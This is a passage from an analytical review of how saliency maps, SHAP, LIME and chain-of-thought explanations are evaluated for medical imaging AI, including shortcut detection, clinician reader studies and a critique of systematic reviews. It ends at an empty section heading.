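
Deletion and insertion curves test whether the features that an explanation ranks highest actually affect the score. For a deletion curve, software removes features in order of attribution, highest first, and records the score after each step. If $S_k$ is the score after removing $k$ of $n$ features, the area under the curve is

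$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{S_{k-1}+S_k}{2}$$

A small area is good because it means the score fell early. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is good.

The invented pneumonia model that uses a lung opacity and a hospital marker can illustrate both curves. It outputs a score of 0.9 when both features are present, 0.6 with the marker alone, 0.3 with the opacity alone and 0.1 with neither.

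| Feature ranked first | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Opacity | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.40 |

Ranking the marker first gives the better result on both curves, as it should, because the model relies more on the marker than on the opacity. However, the curves use only the ranking, so an explanation that gave the marker 0.26 and the opacity 0.25 would score the same as the Shapley values of 0.55 and 0.25.

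A good curve shows that the highlighted areas matter to the model, but not what the model uses within them. The score may also fall because of the masking itself, so a random ranking is a useful control. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports tests on brain MRI scans and COVID-19 X-rays in which random heatmaps sometimes beat established methods on one of two insertion-type curves. This result alone doesn't show whether the heatmaps were poor or the curve was a poor test of them.

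The test can also fail when a model is extremely confident. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, found this with models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. For one model, removing 3 of the 83 features gave almost exactly the same result as removing 82, with both SHAP and LIME, so the test could not show which explanation was better.

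### Repeating the explanation

An explanation method should give the same result when run twice on the same image and model, apart from random variation in methods such as LIME. A comparison of explanations from a model and a retrained copy is harder to interpret. Arun and colleagues trained one type of network twice from different random starts, then trained a second type, and compared the heatmaps using the structural similarity index.

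| Comparison | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of network, retrained | 0.18 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.84 |
| Two types of network | 0.17 to 0.49 | 0.18 to 0.75 |
| Networks trained to mark the disease directly, retrained | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The ranges run from the least to the most consistent of the eight methods. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different features, and faithful heatmaps would then differ too, so a low value is not necessarily a fault. High values can be misleading, because a method that ignores the model, such as an edge detector, would be perfectly consistent. XRAI was the most consistent method in every comparison but was among those that failed the weight test.

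Consistency is therefore reassuring only if the method has also passed the weight test. The technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that some methods do well on other measures but still produce heatmaps that don't depend on the model.

A heatmap should also change when the prediction changes and stay much the same when it doesn't. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested seven heatmap methods for this on slightly altered images from a set of more than 190,000 chest X-rays. Changes in the heatmaps corresponded only weakly to changes in the predictions.

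### Agreement between methods

If an auditor computes several kinds of heatmap and they all highlight the same region, that region is less likely to be an artifact of one method. But methods that share a weakness can all highlight the wrong region, such as a bright watermark that the model ignores.

Disagreement between explanation methods is also ambiguous, because the methods calculate different things. For the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed about which explanations were concentrated on the chest (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79). LIME agreed much less with either (0.06 to 0.45).

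The choice of method can even change which model looks better. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They measured how much each network's heatmaps overlapped before and after fine-tuning, the last stage of training, on 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They used two variants of Grad-CAM:

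| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the difference when they call it a complete reversal. The change in which model ranks first still supports their recommendation that regulatory submissions name the attribution method. A party under audit can influence post hoc explanations, for instance by choosing the method, so an auditor should specify the method and settings in advance.

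### Overlap with experts' markings

Localization is the easiest check for a radiologist to understand, and early radiology studies relied on it heavily. Arun and colleagues treated each pixel's attribution as a score for whether the pixel lies inside the region experts had marked. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when the heatmap covers more of the region and less outside it, and is 1 for a perfect heatmap.

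| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the experts' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is a single fixed map, the same for every patient's X-ray. It localized pneumonia better than every saliency method except XRAI. Two of the methods localized pneumonia better on networks with random weights than on trained ones. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to mark the disease when the user wants to know its location.

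Saporta and colleagues' 2022 benchmark compared saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. As Elangovan and Ting summarize it, all seven methods did substantially worse than the radiologists, by margins that varied with the disease.

Grad-CAM maps from more recent models still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai and colleagues used 520 findings from the same benchmark and counted a hit when the brightest point of the map fell inside the marked region. The hit rate was 0.575 for their convolutional network and 0.381 for their vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists who marked one representative point. The hit rate also depended heavily on the disease. On other X-rays, the convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time and thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time.

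None of these figures measures faithfulness. If a model relies on a hospital marker, a faithful heatmap should highlight the marker rather than the disease. A low hit rate may therefore reflect a problem with either the model or the heatmap, and a high hit rate shows only that the heatmap is plausible.

### Why a plausible map can accompany poor generalization

Many researchers have assumed that a model with heatmaps on the right anatomy will also work at other hospitals. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, started from the same assumption and found little support for it. They built two chest X-ray datasets with a shortcut:

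- In the first, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH.
- In the second, 90% of the training patients with pneumonia had X-rays taken with the beam in one direction.

The test sets reversed these correlations. An ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.70 on the first and 0.20 on the second, compared with 0.93 and 0.76 when the data contained no shortcut. An AUROC of 0.20 means the network usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones, because the shortcut was now correlated with the opposite diagnosis.

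The team then tried training methods meant to make a network ignore everything outside a marked region. The table shows results for pneumonia, where experts had drawn boxes around the disease. Overlap is the area that the heatmap and the box share, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Training | AUROC | Overlap (integrated gradients) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pixels outside the box shuffled | 0.56 | 0.08 |
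| Penalty when the outside changes the network's internal response | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the box | 0.49 | 0.08 |

The network that generalized best had the lowest overlap. Penalizing gradients improved the overlap but left the network no better than guessing. The mismatch between overlap and generalization was weaker in the heart dataset, where the marked region was only a circle that left out the edges of the image. There, the penalty on internal responses raised the overlap from 0.33 to 0.58 but the AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.73.

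A likely reason is that the shortcut also lies inside the marked region. The direction of the X-ray beam changes how the lungs look, as well as the shoulders. A network that detects the direction from the lungs would produce a heatmap that is bright over the lungs. That heatmap could be faithful and plausible, but the network would still fail where beam direction no longer predicts disease. A heatmap can also be bright outside the marked region when the network has learned a useful pattern inside it, because the filter that learned the pattern may respond to similar patterns elsewhere.

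Viviano and colleagues now doubt that saliency maps can diagnose this kind of failure, though they note that their samples were small and their shifts extreme. In an artificial dataset whose shortcut was a small box in one corner, better saliency maps were associated with better generalization, so the maps may still be informative about shortcuts confined to one spot.

### Detecting individual errors at a new hospital

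Hospitals often display a heatmap beside each prediction, hoping that readers will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can serve this purpose when a model is used at a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, then tested both on X-rays from other NIH patients, CheXpert images from Stanford Hospital, and images from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether a particular finding was present in an X-ray. Of the findings that the models flagged, 47–66% were false positives, so there were many errors to detect.

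To measure plausibility, the team outlined the chest region in each X-ray and calculated the enrichment of the heatmap:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.6. A heatmap spread evenly over the image has an $E$ of 1.

The first two rows of the next table give the AUROC of two measures for separating the convolutional network's correct flags from its false ones. Confidence here is the distance between the model's score and its decision threshold. For the last row, the team combined confidence and the agreement between the scores for an X-ray and its mirror image into one detector, calibrated it on NIH patients, and then added enrichment.

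| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was no better than guessing at the two American hospitals. For both models at all three sites, the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment. Grad-CAM passed the weight randomization test for both models, so these results were not caused by heatmaps that did not depend on the networks' weights.

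Adding enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because the relation between plausibility and correctness had reversed. At equal confidence, NIH flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector gave enrichment a negative weight, but in Hanoi such flags were more often right. LIME and SHAP showed the same reversal.

Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to a different mix of findings at each hospital. Errors in the NIH labels may also have contributed, because some of the "false" flags were probably real findings missing from the labels.

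In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%, while keeping only the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment slightly increased the share of false flags.

Enrichment did improve the detection of missed findings, by up to 0.052, in one exploratory analysis where the team also recalibrated the detector with labelled cases from the new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues think it would be better to use such cases to reset the decision thresholds, which transferred badly. At Stanford, the convolutional network's detection rate for fluid in the lungs (edema) fell from 42% to 1%, although the network still ranked these patients fairly well.

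The study tests whether a heatmap can identify an individual error, not whether a model uses a shortcut. A shortcut produces many correct answers, and models make errors for many other reasons. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had an enrichment below 1, so its heatmaps rarely pointed away from the chest. Enrichment also can't distinguish a chest drain from the pneumothorax beside it. The study did not test whether an auditor could find a hospital token in the corner by comparing thousands of heatmaps.

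The results do matter for an auditor who compares the explanations of correct and wrong predictions. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends this comparison but warns that both kinds of prediction may have the same main features. In the cross-hospital study, wrong flags usually looked as plausible as correct ones.

### What clinicians do with explanations

A faithful heatmap is of little use if readers ignore what it shows. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether readers use what heatmaps show, in a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease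 were to be causes.

Each participant first diagnosed two patients without AI. The next six cases came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants also saw heatmaps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
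| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have offset more than half of the harm or added slightly to it. Even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

According to the University of Michigan, the team trained one biased model to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, so clinicians could see evidence of the bias, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

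Lack of preparation may explain part of this. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants did not know AI models could be systematically biased. Clinicians who had been warned or trained might do better, but the trial did not test that.

Newer reader studies also show little benefit from heatmaps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons also completed the three conditions in sequence, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from looking at the scans again.

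Ratings of explanations tend to be more favourable, but they measure only plausibility. In a survey of 97 clinicians covered by the same review, Grad-CAM received high ratings for understandability and trust. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, although the method failed the original weight randomization test.

### Auditors as readers

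Auditors can compare heatmaps from many patients and order further tests, so they might do better than the clinicians Jabbour and colleagues tested. But they don't see the symptoms and laboratory results that could alert a clinician to a wrong prediction.

There is little evidence on auditors themselves. The students who judged the wolf classifier and the participants who rated the dog-breed models decided whether to trust or deploy a model, which is close to an auditor's decision, but the images were of animals. *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis* describes a study with a medical task, in which 30 people took part in a mock pre-deployment audit of a random forest that predicts kidney injury in COVID-19 patients from blood tests and medical history.

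That study examined whether seeing complementary explanations side by side improves people's accuracy and their confidence in understanding a model. Measuring the two separately is sensible because an explanation that increases only confidence would make an audit worse. But the model used patient records, so the study provides little evidence about heatmaps.

These experiments don't show how often a regulator, conformity assessor or hospital safety officer would catch a shortcut in an X-ray model. A direct test would be to give them several diagnostic models, some with planted shortcuts, and count how many shortcuts they catch and how many false alarms they raise, with and without explanations.

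### Written reasoning from vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in words. Many can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor may find a sentence such as "the left lung has collapsed away from the chest wall" easier to judge than a heatmap. But the stated reasons may not match how the model reached its answer, the same problem Xu warns about in language models.

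Training can make written reasoning look more like an expert's. In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,000 medical images in which experts linked each reasoning step to a box drawn on the image. Training on these examples helped models connect their reasoning to the right regions. But as with localization, a model could learn to describe the correct region and still base its diagnosis on something else.

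*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) criticizes *S-Chain* and similar work for improving the reasoning that models write without testing whether the answer depends on it. Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning and letting the model finish from there. Suppose a model writes that a lung has collapsed and diagnoses pneumothorax. A researcher replaces that sentence with one saying that both lungs are fully expanded. If the model still answers "pneumothorax", its answer probably didn't depend on the sentence.

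A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the new sentence as a step in its reasoning or simply deferred to it as text it was given. *Position, Not Provenance* reports that earlier tests used general text-only tasks and did not control for deference, which it describes as the dominant confounder when medical models work with images. Its own tests make clinically meaningful changes to the reasoning while controlling where the text appears to come from.

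Written reasoning does not reliably improve the diagnosis. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that both general and specialized medical models often answered questions about medical images less accurately when they reasoned in writing first. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models perceive subtle signs in the image poorly and that a longer chain of reasoning can compound an early mistake. The drop in accuracy implies that writing the steps affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the steps state the real reasons for the answer.

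An auditor with access only to a model's outputs can still check the reasoning for a suspected shortcut. The auditor adds a hospital marker to an X-ray, with a similar patch elsewhere as a control, and asks for a diagnosis with reasons each time. If only the marker changes the diagnosis and the reasons never mention it, they have left out something that determined the answer. Chapagai and colleagues recommend also testing whether written explanations detect errors at a new hospital better than the model's confidence does.

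## What the systematic reviews measured and what they assert

Six recent reviews of explainable or responsible AI in medicine cover 667 studies in total, though some probably appear in more than one review. None lists shortcut detection among the results it collected. A seventh review is about detecting and correcting shortcuts, but its abstract gives no detection rates.

### How a review arrives at its results

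A systematic review starts with a question and rules for which studies count. The reviewers search databases with fixed terms, screen titles and abstracts, and read the remaining papers in full. They fill in the same form for every included study, a step called data extraction. They usually rate each study's risk of bias, meaning how likely its design is to have distorted its results. If enough studies measured the same outcome in similar ways, the reviewers can pool the results in a meta-analysis. A scoping review follows similar steps but asks what researchers have studied and how, and it often leaves out the risk-of-bias ratings.

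A review can't report an outcome that the original researchers didn't measure, or that its own form has no space for. Suppose 60 studies each train a diagnostic model and publish a few heatmaps that look sensible. The reviewers can correctly report that all 60 had plausible heatmaps. To find out how often explanations reveal a shortcut, they would need

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{models whose shortcut the explanations revealed}}{\text{all models with a shortcut}}$$

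None of the 60 teams checked whether its model used a shortcut, so nobody knows how many of the models did. Without that number, the reviewers can't calculate how often the explanations detect shortcuts, and another 600 studies of the same kind wouldn't change this. The reviewers would also need models without a shortcut to calculate how often the explanations wrongly indicate one.

### The review of the Clever Hans effect

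*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, November 2024) is the review that addresses the problem most directly. It covers 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analyzes 37 of them in detail. It divides the methods in these papers into three classes of detection and three of mitigation. The table pairs each class with a study that seems to fit it, whether or not that study is among the 37.

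| Purpose | Class | A method that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Model-centric | Probing a trained network for the patient's age, as Brown and colleagues did |
| Detection | Data-centric | Ranking recorded attributes before training, as Drenkow and colleagues did |
| Detection | Uncertainty and bias-based | Comparing error rates between patients with and without a chest drain, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did |
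| Mitigation | Data manipulation | Retraining on images without coloured patches, as Nauta and colleagues did |
| Mitigation | Feature disentanglement and suppression | Removing a concept's direction from the neuron responses, as Pahde and colleagues did |
| Mitigation | Domain knowledge-driven | Penalizing a network for responding to pixels outside an expert's box, as Viviano and colleagues did |

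This scheme has no separate class for explanations. Saliency maps and surrogate models seem to fit best with the model-centric methods, because they examine a model after training. A developer who submits only heatmaps has used one kind of model-centric method and nothing from the other two detection classes. The heatmaps don't show whether the scanner predicts the label in the training data, or whether the model fails on untreated patients.

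The abstract doesn't rank the classes or give their success rates. It would be difficult to rank them fairly using separate experiments. If one paper reports that saliency maps found nine of ten planted tags, and another that probes found four of ten scanner patterns, the difference may be entirely due to the type of shortcut. Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues recommend standardized benchmarks so that researchers can test different methods on the same models. They also call for automated detection tools and more work that combines detection with mitigation. One attempt is the framework by Pahde and colleagues, which reveals a shortcut and then retrains the model.

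Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues also state that most researchers who apply machine learning to medical images neither check their models for shortcuts nor mention the problem. This is plausible, but papers selected for their work on shortcuts can't show how common such checks are elsewhere. Measuring that would require a random sample of medical imaging studies and a count of how many checked for shortcuts.

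Researchers who write a paper about a shortcut have usually planted it or had some reason to look for it. An auditor with no particular suspicion could therefore learn little, even from a complete table of successes in the 37 papers, about how often explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody expected. The review also predates several of the more sceptical tests, such as the 2026 experiments with watermarked photographs and with heatmaps at new hospitals.

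### Cancer imaging: 371 studies

The largest of the other reviews is *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, by Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026). They last searched PubMed and Scopus on 20 October 2025, for studies published between 2017 and December 2024. They screened 2,324 records and included 371 studies. For each study, they recorded the cancer, the type of image, the model, the explanation method, any validation of the explanations, and whether the code was available.

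Most studies (305, or 82.2%) used only post hoc explanations. Only 21 relied entirely on models that people can interpret directly, and 45 combined the two. Just over half of the studies, 193, reported validating their explanations in some way. In 104 of these, experts or users did the validation, typically by judging whether an explanation looked plausible. Ten used quantitative metrics.

The figure of ten undercounts the studies that used metrics, because another 74 combined several kinds of validation, often expert feedback with some metric. But most of the metrics didn't measure the explanations. Fotopoulos and colleagues note that researchers commonly used measures such as the area under the curve, which usually score the model's predictions, so a model that reads a hospital tag can do very well on them.

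The review describes no risk-of-bias assessment, though scoping reviews often omit one. Its list of extracted items doesn't include shortcuts, and it mentions spurious cues only in passing, when describing counterfactual methods intended to reduce them. Fotopoulos and colleagues did look for work on fairness, and found that few studies had examined bias as part of their explanations or whether explanations differ between groups of patients. Only 65 studies shared their code, so an outsider could not easily rerun the explanations in most of the others.

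### Dental imaging: 61 studies

Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, looked more closely at how researchers test explanations. They searched six databases in April and May 2026 and included 61 studies. Their data extraction form covered the explanation method, how the researchers evaluated it, trust and usability, and external validation.

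| What the dental studies did | Studies (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Checked whether explanations were anatomically plausible | 56 |
| Had clinicians or other experts review the explanations | 28 |
| Ran a structured study with human readers | 16 |
| Compared explanations with marked regions, using a formal localization measure | 6 |
| Measured usability | 3 |
| Tested the model on independent data from another institution or location | 2 |
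| Measured clinicians' trust | 1 |
| Tested faithfulness | 0 |

The count of zero depends partly on what qualifies as a formal test of faithfulness. Eight studies evaluated explanations quantitatively in other ways, and two used ablation, which means removing a component and measuring the effect. Al-Hammad and colleagues counted none of these as formal tests. A looser definition might have added a study or two, still far fewer than the 56 plausibility checks.

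The results for faithfulness and external validation are most worrying together, because no study did both and 59 did neither. If a dental model relied on a clinic's own image marker, external validation might expose it, and a faithfulness test might show that a reassuring heatmap was wrong. A plausibility check would probably pass a model whose heatmap was bright on the tooth, whatever the model had used to make its diagnosis.

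Al-Hammad and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in 48 of the studies, unclear in 12 and low in one. They used tools for judging diagnostic accuracy and prediction studies, so the ratings are weak evidence of the quality of the explanations. The team points out that no standard tool exists for rating how well a study evaluated its explanations.

The review's introduction warns that a dental model can reach the right answer through shortcuts such as irrelevant anatomy, artefacts or acquisition markers, and that a plausible heatmap can make such a model seem credible. But the review did not record whether the original researchers looked for shortcuts. It therefore provides good evidence about how dental researchers test explanations, but doesn't show how often those explanations would expose a shortcut.

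### Three broader reviews

*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 124 studies of medical imaging from 2019 to 2024. It gives no search date and describes no risk-of-bias assessment. The review is presented as a survey of all medical imaging, but its search was restricted to computer science and its search terms included "medical image segmentation", the task of outlining organs or lesions, so its counts may not represent diagnostic models in general.

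The counts are also hard to rely on. Fayaz and colleagues report that 10 of the 124 studies formally evaluated their explanations, but later state that none of the studies used formal evaluation metrics. Their yearly figures add up to 110 studies, not 124. Several of the ten evaluations seem to have measured the wrong thing. For one endoscopy model, the review lists accuracy and precision as the metrics and "Enhances trust" as the finding, although neither metric measures trust.

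Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies from 2020 to 2025: 10 on imaging, 16 on diagnosis and 10 on rehabilitation. They recorded the models, explanation methods, study designs and data sources. SHAP appeared in 21 studies, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. They observe that many imaging studies present explanations without systematically testing whether they are faithful or stable, which makes it hard to tell whether the heatmaps reflect the model's reasoning.

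*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) is the smallest review, with 24 studies from 2020 to 2025. It is titled as a systematic review but described in the text as a scoping mini-review. The published article still contains a note to the authors to check their database counts against the search log before resubmission. Most of the 24 studies used explanations, while three examined fairness and one examined how clinicians respond to explanations. The authors rated overall concern about quality as high for 18 studies.

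This review is still useful for the performance figures it collects. One of its studies reported 99% accuracy in detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays and explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, but tested the model only on benchmark data. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks also looked nearly perfect until the team tested them on data from other sources, a test that the four explanation methods can't replace. Fahad and colleagues similarly advise readers to treat high accuracy as preliminary without external and prospective validation.

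### What explanations do for clinicians

The review with the most relevant outcomes is *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* It searched five databases up to 17 November 2025 and included 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of medical images. It recorded six outcomes, and the table covers only studies that measured an outcome explicitly, for example with a questionnaire or a diagnostic test.

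| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed, none or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Preference between methods | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Safety here means whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. It is the outcome closest to detecting a shortcut, but the fewest studies measured it and its results were the weakest. In one study, clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time in a test that included deliberately misclassified cases. Both positive results came from formats designed to make clinicians think more carefully, one of which presented evidence for and against a diagnosis.

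Even a good safety result would not show that clinicians can find shortcuts. A clinician can reject a wrong prediction without knowing why the model made it. When a shortcut leads to a correct prediction, the clinician has no error to catch.

The counts of positive studies can also include improvements that did not come from explanations. The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions include the study of 35 neurosurgeons, in which nearly all of the improvement came from the AI's predictions and adding heatmaps made no significant difference.

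Most of the studies were small, with a median of ten participants. The largest had 118, whom the review describes as non-experts. The review's inclusion rules required participants to be health professionals, yet its total of 861 clinicians seems to include these 118 people. Its risk-of-bias ratings (31 high, 13 moderate and 8 low) add up to 52, one more than the number of studies.

The search also seems to have missed an important randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, which had 457 participants and included deliberately biased models. Few studies come closer to testing whether explanations reveal a model's bias. The review describes a later experiment, with 92 radiologists, as the largest it found in which different groups saw different kinds of explanation. In that experiment, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions.

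The best evidence about routine use comes from one of the few studies in a working clinic, where 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The physicians did not change their diagnoses. Because they received the predictions and heatmaps together, the study can't show whether the heatmaps would have exposed a faulty model.

### Tracing a common claim

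The next table compares the reviews. Where a review gives no search date, it shows the years that the included studies cover.

| Review | Last search or years covered | Studies | Risk of bias | Shortcut detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues | 2010–2024 | 37 analysed in detail | No ratings in the abstract | Main subject, but no rates in the abstract |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 20 October 2025 | 371 | No assessment described | Not a listed outcome |
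| Al-Hammad and colleagues | April–May 2026 | 61 | 48 high, 12 unclear, 1 low | Not a listed outcome; discussed in the introduction |
| Review of clinicians' perspectives | 17 November 2025 | 51 | 31 high, 13 moderate, 8 low | Not a listed outcome; safety is the closest |
| Fayaz and colleagues | 2019–2024 | 124 | No assessment described | Asserted without a citation |
| Aravindkumar and colleagues | 2020–2025 | 36 | Assessed as part of the methods | Not a listed outcome; four shortcut studies cited as motivation |
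| Fahad and colleagues | 2020–2025 | 24 | 18 high, 1 moderate to high, 5 moderate | Not a listed outcome |

None of the six general reviews measured whether explanations expose shortcuts before a model reaches patients, though the claim that they do is common in this literature. Fayaz and colleagues make a strong version of the claim, calling explainability essential for ensuring that predictions rest on clinically relevant patterns "rather than spurious correlations". They say this in their definition of explainability and cite no source for it. The word "ensuring" is also hard to reconcile with a later section of the same review, which reports that some methods produce visual explanations even for networks without proper training.

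Aravindkumar and colleagues are more careful. They cite four studies of models that relied on artefacts, and conclude from these failures that people need methods to help them examine a model's behaviour. They also warn that an explanation can mislead if it is unstable or unfaithful. Readers can check their argument against the four studies.

The first is the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. According to the review, networks trained to detect pneumonia recognized hospitals' metal tokens and used them as a proxy instead of signs of the disease. This conflates two findings, because the tokens were a clue for a separate network trained to identify the hospital. The main evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital's identity came from comparing test scores and varying the training data, neither of which requires an explanation method.

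The second, the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues, supports the claim best. Saliency maps helped the team identify particular shortcuts, although the team already had reason to suspect the models. The review also says that the models used such shortcuts instead of signs of disease in the lungs, but the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs too.

The third is a 2019 melanoma study by Winkler and colleagues, which the review cites for a model that focused on rulers. The paper's title refers to surgical skin markings, so the review may have confused two artefacts. The fourth is a 2018 study of lung cancer tissue slides by Coudray and colleagues, which the review cites to show that a model could exploit staining patterns or other artefacts unrelated to the tumour. The review presents both as examples of shortcuts but does not indicate how anyone found them.

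Explanations clearly helped in only one of the four cited studies, where they helped identify shortcuts in models that the researchers already distrusted. The other three support the claim that accurate models can rely on artefacts, which is a good reason to test a model but doesn't show that explanations are a reliable way to do so. The four do not include the planted-shortcut experiments, which test that reliability directly and have mixed results.

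### When popularity looks like merit

Most of the reviews count how often researchers used each method. Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of explanation methods in dental imaging, and for 20 of 101 in the review of clinicians' perspectives. Fotopoulos and colleagues attribute the dominance of post hoc methods largely to convenience, since these methods are easy to apply and work with many models. Grad-CAM's frequent use therefore may not mean that it suits medical images especially well. Fotopoulos and colleagues also found that fewer than a third of the studies that used SHAP had experts check whether the results agreed with clinical reasoning.

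Aravindkumar and colleagues found that imaging studies mostly used heatmaps, while studies of diagnosis and rehabilitation mostly used SHAP and LIME. They describe this as a consistent "method-modality fit", but their counts show only which methods researchers chose. Showing a fit would require comparing the methods on the same task and finding that the usual choice worked better. Al-Hammad and colleagues correctly conclude from a similar pattern that frequent use does not establish a method's superiority.

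Advice based on common practice can be risky for an auditor. Fayaz and colleagues recommend fast methods such as Grad-CAM when time is short, and suggest that developers may reserve LIME and SHAP for later audits of predictions with confidence below 85%. This might save computing time, but it would exclude many of the predictions an auditor most needs to see. DeGrave and colleagues showed with their marker-swapping test that a model with a strong shortcut can be extremely confident.

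### The failures that nobody records

Al-Hammad and colleagues acknowledge that studies with favourable results may be more likely to be published. Shortcuts add a less familiar problem, because teams that miss one usually don't know they have.

Suppose 100 teams compute heatmaps for models that all rely on a shortcut, and 30 of the teams spot it in the heatmaps. Such a finding makes an interesting paper, so 25 of them publish it. The other 70 teams see nothing unusual and publish their models as successes, with the normal-looking heatmaps as evidence.

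A review of shortcut detection would find 25 successes and no failures, although the true detection rate is 30%. A review of explanation methods would find the other 70 papers and count them as studies with plausible heatmaps. Both reviews would have searched and counted correctly. The 70 misses would be published, but nothing in the papers would identify them as misses.

This is a reason for caution about the 56 dental studies that checked plausibility. Some of those models may rely on a shortcut, and the published checks can't show which ones. Reviewers sometimes test for publication bias by comparing the results of small and large studies, but these studies have no common outcome to compare. Researchers who plant shortcuts, however, know which models are faulty and can count how many go undetected.

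Percentages also depend on the denominator. In the cancer review, the ten studies with quantitative metrics are 5.2% of those that validated their explanations but 2.7% of all 371 studies. The dental review included only studies that used an explanation method, so it can't show what share of dental AI research uses explanations or whether models with explanations are safer than models without them.

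### Why mapping is still useful

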